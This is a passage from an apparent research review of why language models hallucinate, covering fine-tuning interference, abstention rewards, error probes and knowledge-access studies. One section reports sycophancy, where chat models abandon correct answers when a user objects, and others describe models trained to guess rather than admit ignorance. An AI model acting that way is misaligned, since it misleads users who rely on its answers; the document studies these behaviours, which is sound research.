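Accuracy on facts that a model used to get right could also drop because learning new facts damages old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, began by reproducing the drop in small open-weight models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

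The researchers then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Fine-tuning on a million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for the same number of facts about places with identifiers. If fine-tuning taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, the two drops should have been similar, because the model had to learn unknown facts in both cases.

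Partly scrambled names gave intermediate results. With 10,000 new facts, the losses were 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two degrees of scrambling, and 10.3 for realistic names. The base model's activations for these names were increasingly similar, in the same order, to its activations for real cities. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the network represents the two names similarly.

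Self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, greatly reduced the interference. The drop in accuracy on highly known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. In a more realistic test, on 15,000 examples from a public set of instructions, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

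This is strong evidence against reading Gekhman and colleagues' main result as learned guessing. The damage looks more like the competition between associations. But the test covered only facts the model had reliably recalled before fine-tuning, so answering was the right response. The experiment therefore leaves open whether fine-tuning on unknown facts also makes a model more likely to answer questions it has never had the answer to.

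### What unfamiliar examples teach

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied exactly those questions. Their hypothesis is that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question from anything it already knows, but can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It ends up with one blind guess that suits all of them:

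*P*_unf = the answer distribution with the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples

When someone later asks an unfamiliar question, the model falls back on this distribution.

A multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B shows the effect. Researchers trained the model separately on two versions of a dataset. In both, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but in the second they were always B or C, half each. Both of the resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

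Kang and colleagues then used short trivia questions and changed only the training labels:

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples, it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar test questions.
- With the same proportion of "I don't know" labels, but assigned without regard to familiarity, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

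The last result shows that a model must be trained to abstain on questions it can't answer, not just trained on enough abstentions. Those questions differ from one model to another, so example dialogues that one developer prepares for its own model may teach another model to guess.

The same paper tested the scoring argument with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. It used two reward functions, both of which gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, so guessing never scored lower than abstaining. The second gave 0 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected score only if 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, where *p* is the probability of being right. This means *p* must be above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the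 first function increasingly guessed, and the one trained with the second increasingly abstained.

This is the causal evidence the case study lacks, since changing the reward for abstaining was enough to turn a model that guesses into one that abstains. But it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and two narrow tasks. It also concerns the reward used in training, whereas Kalai and colleagues' argument is mostly about the tests developers use to choose between finished models.

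### The hallucination tax

Reward functions that give nothing for abstaining are common. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often train it on math problems with known solutions and reward only correct final answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this training affects abstention in four open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

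Researchers trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number, and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. All four models declined fewer of these questions after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. On most of the tests, the trained models declined fewer than 10% of the questions.

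Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares training with and without these problems. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
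| Declined, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Declined, SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Correct, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Correct, competition mathematics (AMC23) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a larger share, 30%, before it learned to decline reliably. Larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

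The high rates on SelfAware show that a model can apply what it learned from mathematics to factual questions, but not that it learned to recognize what it doesn't know. Nobody can answer a question about the location of all aliens, whereas some models may have learned Elin Marwick's birthday. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment can't show whether the retrained models also began to decline ordinary factual questions that they could have answered. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the altered problems in the training data and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

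### What rewarding abstention gains and costs

A more direct remedy is to reward the model for abstaining on questions it would get wrong. The usual scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of success on every question. It proposes basing the reward for abstaining on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. The reward is +1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, because at that success rate attempting and abstaining still have the same expected reward. The new reward changes how strongly training pushes the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to attempt those it usually gets right.

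*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, across several models and datasets, that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward determined the balance between reducing wrong answers and preserving performance.

The main danger is that a model learns to abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens with the +1, 0, −1 scheme. A common training method samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven responses are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −7/8, so the abstention, which scores 0, is reinforced. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all score the average, and the model learns nothing more from that question. It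 has also stopped making attempts that might have found the right answer.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme. Even when a scoring rule makes abstaining at the right moments the best policy, training under that rule can end in a much worse one. According to the paper, the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, can also fail. The proposed repair is close to an earlier method that rewards a model for correct answers and for stating its confidence accurately, instead of treating abstention as a separate choice.

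### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Another difficulty with open rubrics is that a model might abstain more just because the prompt mentions abstention, regardless of the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in 12 versions of four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should increase abstention, instead lowered it by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by less than one point with it. Like the larger models in Kalai and colleagues' case study, all 12 models scored worse at a threshold of 75% than a model that always abstains.

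One possible cause was that the models had no good estimate of their chance of being right. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt gave the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct (80%, for example), and the threshold. With that probability, a model that followed the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037. Even a gradual response centred on the right thresholds would have scored about 0.22.

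Training helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on examples with stated thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow new ones. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon set in advance.

The frontier models in the case study at least responded in the right direction, so the almost complete lack of response may be a weakness of small models. But for both groups, a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

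### Agreement with a mistaken user

A model can also write a falsehood because a user has suggested it. If a chatbot correctly gives Elin Marwick's birthday as March 14 and the user objects, it may apologise and offer another date. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The model had already retrieved the correct fact, so rewarding it for abstaining when unsure would not necessarily prevent the error.

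*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often models abandon correct answers when challenged. To make sure that a model could answer the questions, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that it got right twice, the second time with the options swapped. After an objection with no argument behind it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 38.6% of its answers, Mistral-7B-Instruct 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B-it 0.8%.

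The usual explanation is that post-training rewards answers that people like, and people like to hear that they are right. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested it by comparing 13 versions of open models from five families, from the base model to the released chatbot. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they only counted changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends both on how strongly the user's claim affects the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the two separately:

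gap = log *p*(model's own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the user's answer 0.10, a gap of 2.1 in natural log probability. Another gives them 0.50 and 0.25, a gap of 0.7. If the user's suggestion shifts both models by 1.5 toward the user's answer, only the second model changes its answer.

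With this measure, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. Pretraining on ordinary text could well produce this, because an answer in a document usually agrees with a claim made just before it. Post-training changed the strength of the effect but not which sources had more influence.

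When the user objected to an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it. Every post-trained version dropped its answer more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held the answer. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should keep the answers it held most firmly.

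Some of these post-trained versions had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, so training on human preferences can't be the only source of the behaviour. Other studies that Yao and colleagues cite disagree about where it starts. One found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time when challenged, while another found that giving in increases mainly during preference training. Base models are not trained to hold conversations, and the studies present the challenge to them in different ways, which may partly explain the disagreement.

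## Was the right answer available when the model erred?

When a model states a correct date and then abandons it because a user objects, the right answer was clearly available to it. But we usually can't tell from a false answer whether the model had stored the right one.

Researchers disagree about whether models err more often because they lack a fact or because they fail to produce one they have. If the fact is missing, the model needs more or better training text, enough parameters to retain it, or a search tool. If the fact is present, more text may do little, and developers need to improve how the model retrieves facts or chooses between candidate answers.

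Part of the disagreement is over what "available" means. It could mean that the model can complete the passage from which it learned the fact, that it gives the right answer some probability, or that it ranks the right answer above wrong ones when given a list of answers. A model can do one of these without the others, and the main studies measure different ones.

### Facts from Wikipedia, in and out of context

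In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the title, empty shelves are facts that a model never stored, and lost keys are facts that it stored but can't retrieve. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each fact. One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

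- Two encoding tasks give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question about who the bassist was.
- Four knowledge questions come without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson helped to form. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.
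- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the knowledge questions with four options each.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a language model graded the answers. The grade for a question is:

*g* = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

It leaves out abstentions and answers too vague to judge, which were rare. A fact counts as encoded if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if *g* is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The researchers tested knowledge with and without thinking (a chain of thought before the answer). They tested encoding only without thinking, to stop models from working the answer out step by step from other facts.

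The table divides the facts into five groups for three of the strongest models in the study, though stronger models have since been released.

| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
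| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models encode 95–98% of the facts, although the figure for GPT-5.2 is 92%. Without thinking, the same models could not recall 25–33% of the facts (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%). Even for GPT-5.2, more than 70% of the facts it got wrong when thinking were encoded.

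Popular and obscure facts also differed more in recall than in encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled without thinking 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. It is surprising at first that thinking helps with recall, because answering a question such as where Oasis played their first show takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of eight is right by luck. It might let the model derive the answer, for instance from facts about music clubs in Manchester.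 Or it might produce text that resembles the original context, which helps the model recall the fact.

More variety can't be the main explanation for these models, because thinking also raised the number of questions they answered correctly almost every time. Choosing between recall and derivation is harder. A model that has encoded a fact has probably encoded related facts too, so derivation would also work better on encoded facts. The researchers favour recall because each fact takes only one step. That is reasonable, but the models could still be making educated guesses from related facts.

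### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

WikiProfile makes it much easier for a fact to count as encoded than as known. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and its failures are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 0.9⁴ = 66%. The gap would be 33 percentage points, about the size of GPT-5's, even though the two kinds of question were equally hard.

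Real failures are not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect. Calderon and colleagues defend the different standards by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. That is a sensible definition of robust knowledge, but a person who asks a chatbot one question needs only one right answer. The share of facts that fail at least one of four tests is larger than the share of ordinary questions that the model answers incorrectly.

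The direct questions allow a fairer comparison because they ask for the same name as the encoding tasks. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. The full definition therefore gives a failure rate of about 35%, but roughly half of that depends on the reverse questions. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of the encoded facts, which is a substantial gap.

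A failed reverse question may not show a lost key. If the network learned only the link from the band to Paterson, as the reversal curse suggests, the link from Paterson to the band may be missing. Calderon and colleagues reply that models recognise the right answer in multiple-choice form. In that form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. But the options include the name Love and Money, so a model can find the answer by following the learned link from the band to its bassist, Paterson, without having a link in the other direction.

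The encoding tasks have the opposite weakness, since the article may help a model guess. The text before the missing name averages 116 words. The researchers used a language model to screen out easily guessed facts. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14% of the rest, so the passages rarely give away the answer on their own. A large model might still guess by combining the passage with related facts. It could not guess Bobby Paterson's name this way, but a city or a year is easier. Running the same tasks on articles about events after a model's training ended would be a useful control.

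Even a model that has memorised the name may have memorised it only as the continuation of that passage. The name is then stored in its parameters, but the model may not reliably produce it when somebody asks who the band's bassist is.

The largest limit on the 95–98% figure is the choice of facts. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to give it priority in training. They also dropped any question if a model with Google Search found several answers or asked for clarification, which favours facts that are easy to find online. The statistical account is about facts that appear once in the training text or not at all. Page views don't identify such facts because they only count readers. A model could encode nearly all of WikiProfile and still lack most people's birthdays.

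### The probability of the right first token

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for the right answer in a model's probabilities as it begins to answer. They used trivia questions with short answers, so the first token an instruction-tuned model produces is normally the start of the answer itself.

One answer can begin in several ways, so they added up the probabilities of all the beginnings:

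*P*_mass = Σ *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* that can begin an accepted form of the right answer

For each question, they took the dataset's list of accepted names, added versions with different capitalization and spacing, and collected the first token of each. This usually gave 12 to 20 tokens.

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Together with rarer variants, these tokens gave the right answer a *P*_mass of 0.501. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", as in "Moscow", because it was the most likely single token, at 0.312.

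Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a *P*_mass of at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and their nine base versions, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions each. In the instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16–47% of the errors. The table shows the smallest and largest of these models in each family.

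| Instruction-tuned model | Errors | Commitment failures | First token fits, later text wrong | First token wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 372 | 81 (2.9% of errors) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 663 | 114 (6.0% of errors) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 317 | 84 (3.3% of errors) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 610 | 170 (10.2% of errors) |

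The last two columns matter most. In about four fifths of commitment failures, the model chose a token that can begin the right answer and then continued with something else. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the token "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even though the model may have given "Smith" no probability. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their measure can't distinguish whether the model gave the rest of the right answer any probability, but their headline range of 16–47% includes all such cases.

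In the larger models, the second token usually fitted an accepted name as well, in 77% of these cases for the tuned Qwen2.5-72B and 83% for the tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The study's example is "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington". This is puzzling because the study graded answers by substring matching, so a response containing "George Washington" would normally pass. Some of the other errors may be right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names.

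The stricter kind of commitment failure, in which the model's first token fits no accepted name, is better evidence that a wrong answer displaced the right one, but it makes up only 2.9–10.2% of errors. Even this figure can be inflated because different answers may begin with the same token. In the Saint Basil's example, the 0.131 for "C" also includes any other answer that begins with that token. A model that is unsure between four candidates may also give the right one a probability of 0.25 without having firmly stored the fact. Meeting the 0.2 threshold therefore doesn't establish that larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer", as the paper's subtitle puts it.

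Probability split among several spellings of the right answer explains few of these failures in the larger tuned models. Yeom and colleagues compared 128 strict commitment failures in the tuned Qwen3.5-9B with 840 correct answers whose *P*_mass was also at least 0.2. The right answer's strongest token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. The appendix shows that the right answer's total probability was nearly the same as its strongest token's, at about 0.26 and 0.79. The right answer therefore had little probability in the failures, and nearly all of it was on one spelling, which contradicts the main text's explanation that it was spread over several.

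The researchers confirmed this by changing the decoding rule to merge spelling variants before choosing the most likely answer. The change corrected 5.7% of the strict failures in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 6.7% in that of Qwen2.5-72B, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in their tuned versions.

### Base models and tuned models compared

According to Yeom and colleagues, instruction tuning makes large models assign high probability to their wrong answers. In strict failures, the wrong first token had an average probability of 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest. In the base models, that average stayed around 0.3 at every size.

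Tuning therefore seems to make a large model more confident in its errors, but this doesn't show that tuning makes such errors more common. Commitment failures make up a similar share of errors in the large base models, and the comparison changes with the threshold.

| Minimum *P*_mass | Qwen2.5-72B, base / tuned | Llama-3.1-70B, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.9% / 44.3% | 55.7% / 53.6% |
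| 0.2 | 41.8% / 40.7% | 39.5% / 47.0% |
| 0.4 | 27.4% / 35.6% | 20.2% / 37.4% |

The base versions have more commitment failures than the tuned versions at a threshold of 0.1 but fewer at 0.4, as one would expect if tuning moves probabilities away from the middle of the range. In both versions, many wrong answers start with the same likely token as the right answer.

The small Qwen base models can't be compared this way. They tend to begin their output with a line break, so the first token carries little information about the answer, and three of the four have commitment failure rates of 2% or less.

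For answers in full sentences, the paper's results conflict. In the main text, when Qwen3.5-9B was about to write a wrong name, the right one had an average *P*_mass of 0.77. An appendix on the same model and kind of prompt describes wrong answers in which the right name had almost no probability at any point. The two analyses may have selected different responses, but until that is clear, the measure is informative only for short answers.

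### Answers a model ranks first but never writes

A model's activations can also contain a trace of the right answer when nothing the model writes includes it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers.

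For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer by hand if it was not among them. They then scored every distinct answer in several ways, and measured how well each method ranked them:

*K* = share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score

The external methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method was a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations after the model processes the question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks answers better than any external method, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition.

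One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows two of the scoring methods for Gemma.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
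| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. The right answer has the higher probability of being generated in three pairs, so *K* is 0.375 by that measure. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight, which gives a *K* of 1. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

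The probe had a higher average *K* than the best external method for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other external methods, so a user who already has the right answer can use these models to check some facts that they rarely generate.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that the model had a probability below 0.01 of generating the right answer.

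A probe that ranked answers at random would also sometimes put the right one first, so the 9% has to be judged against the number of distinct wrong answers. With five wrong candidates, random ranking would put the right answer first one time in six. That would be enough to explain the 9%, which is about one in six of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. But questions about authors and spouses probably produced many more than five wrong candidates, which would make chance a poor explanation. Random ranking can't explain the overall gap in *K*, which was statistically significant for all 12 combinations of model and question type.

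Ranking the correct answer highly is also weaker evidence of knowledge than recalling it. The probe only has to score a supplied answer above the others, and "Volvo Buses" may score well on a question that contains "Volvo" even if the model has stored little about the B58. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing relations that are hard to guess and by comparing many candidates for the same question.

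The practical gain was small. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one with the best probe score raised this to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer by hand wherever the samples lacked it, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time, but users could not get that improvement without someone supplying the answer. If these facts are stored, choosing better among a model's own answers will not recover most of them.

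### Errors built on an earlier error

A model can also make a false claim because of something it has just written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it wasn't, then gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is actually 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

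When a model begins its answer with "Yes" or "No", it has to choose that word in a single step, before it has written out any working, and some problems need more steps than that. Once the word is in the text, the most likely continuation is an explanation that agrees with it. For example, an explanation of why a prime number isn't prime needs factors, and any factors the model writes will be false.

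Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT with three sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and the answer was always yes. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether they connected two cities, which they never did. A wrong answer therefore led the model to make a specific claim the researchers could check, such as a senator's name.

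Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. The researchers then took the false claims from each model's explanations and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. For example, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about Hale separately, it gave his college as Bowdoin.

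Every claim in the second conversation was false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would have scored well without recognising anything. The models did not have that tendency in general, since their errors about senators and flights began with a wrong "Yes". But a question about one named senator may be easier to answer than one about all senators, and it may also make the models more cautious. Asking about true claims in the same form would show how much of the 87% came from recognising false ones.

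Only the senator questions require the model to recall facts from memory. Testing for prime numbers is calculation, and the prompt lists the flights. The experiment is good evidence that an early commitment can cause later false claims, but only a third of it concerns errors in recalling facts.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made both models reason before committing to an answer. They then answered all the senator questions correctly, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Reasoning first did not remove the effect, though, because later steps often built on a mistake in an earlier one. Raising the sampling temperature made little difference.

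These models are now several generations old, and many current models write a chain of thought by default, so the 2023 error rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Later tests reuse parts of the method. TrapQA also tests the decisive facts separately, and WikiProfile shows that writing before answering still helps newer models with plain factual questions. Neither test measures how often a current model defends an early mistake with claims it would reject elsewhere.

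### An experiment that would separate absence from failed access

All four studies use a model's behaviour or activations to infer whether it has stored a fact. None compares the model with an otherwise identical one that never read the fact, which would remove most of the doubt about whether the model was guessing.

Researchers could train two models on the same text except for the birthdays of invented people. Model A reads the parish page with Elin Marwick's birthday as March 14, and model B reads it with October 9. The researchers then ask both models for the date in different settings, such as after the opening of the parish page and in an ordinary question. In each setting, they measure how far each model favours the date it read:

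trace = log [*p*_A(March 14) / *p*_A(October 9)] − log [*p*_B(March 14) / *p*_B(October 9)]

If both models favour March because the page mentions spring, the effect cancels out. With random differences between the two training runs averaged over thousands of invented people, a positive trace can come only from the dates themselves. When model A gives a wrong date, the pattern of traces would point to the cause:

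| Trace after the opening of the page | Trace in an ordinary question | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The model has not retained the date in a form that these prompts can reach |
| Clear | None | The date is stored, but the question does not bring it out |
| Clear | Clear | The question brings the date out, but another date has a higher probability |

The experiment should also vary how many times each birthday appears, to cover rare and common facts. It would probably show that storage comes in degrees, with a weak trace after one appearance and a stronger one after ten.

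Even if the researchers found no trace of the date, it might still be stored, and another prompt might bring it out. The last step is therefore to try the remedies. The researchers could train both models to answer questions about other people's birthdays, without showing them Elin Marwick's again. If model A then gave her birthday as March 14 and model B gave it as October 9, both dates must already have been stored, because the new training contained neither. If only more copies of the parish page helped, the practical problem would be missing data.

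## Can a model's internal state show that it does not know?

If a chatbot's activations reliably looked different whenever it was about to give a false answer, developers could train it to abstain or warn the user at those moments. Researchers agree that activations differ on average between right and wrong answers, but they disagree about why. Some think models carry a usable sign of their own errors. Others think the difference comes from something that often accompanies errors, such as an unfamiliar name or the style of the false answers in a test.

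The two views predict different results for false answers about familiar subjects. A detector of errors should still flag these answers, while a detector of unfamiliarity should miss them.

### How a probe works

Researchers usually train a probe in four steps:

1. They put a large set of questions to a model and grade its answers.
2. For each answer, they save the activations *x* at one layer and one token.
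3. They fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that a score is high for false answers and low for right ones. The language model itself does not change.
4. They score the answers to questions that the probe has not seen.

The usual score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Suppose the layer had only two activations instead of thousands, and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. If the activations are (1.5, 0.5) when the model gives August 12 as Elin Marwick's birthday, then *w*·*x* + *b* = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The table adds invented scores for six other test answers.

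| Grade | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| False | 0.82, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Right | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

The false answer has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one false and one right answer here. The AUROC, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a developer can't use it to choose a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 would catch two of the three false answers and wrongly flag one right answer.

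Classifiers more complex than linear probes seem to add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the two methods' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. The choice of test data matters much more, because a probe can use any pattern that its training and test questions share.

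### Self-assessment

Early evidence for a usable signal came from models' judgements of their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, showed it to the same model and measured P(True), the probability the model gave to the answer being true. P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did this better in larger models. Models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true, but showing a model several other answers it had sampled improved its estimates.

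"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The target was the share of a model's sampled answers that were right. After training on trivia, the prediction still helped to separate questions the model could and couldn't answer in arithmetic, programming and story completion, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

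Two results suggest that P(IK) measures more than how hard a question is for any model. Adding a relevant source text to a trivia question raised P(IK), even though the question itself hadn't changed. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly capable models with different pretraining data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This advantage was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of P(IK)'s ability to predict success.

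In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell examined a model's activations instead of its stated judgement. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes their method. They wrote true and false statements on various topics, fed them to a model one at a time, saved the activations from an internal layer, and trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones. This tests whether activations reflect the truth of statements supplied to the model. A model's own false answers are a harder case, because the model has just given them a high probability.

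### Where in an answer the signal is strongest

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on models' own answers, using ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They left out refusals. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of the prompt or of the response. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

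The table gives AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models. The first row uses only the lowest score that the model gave to any token of the exact answer, and no activations.

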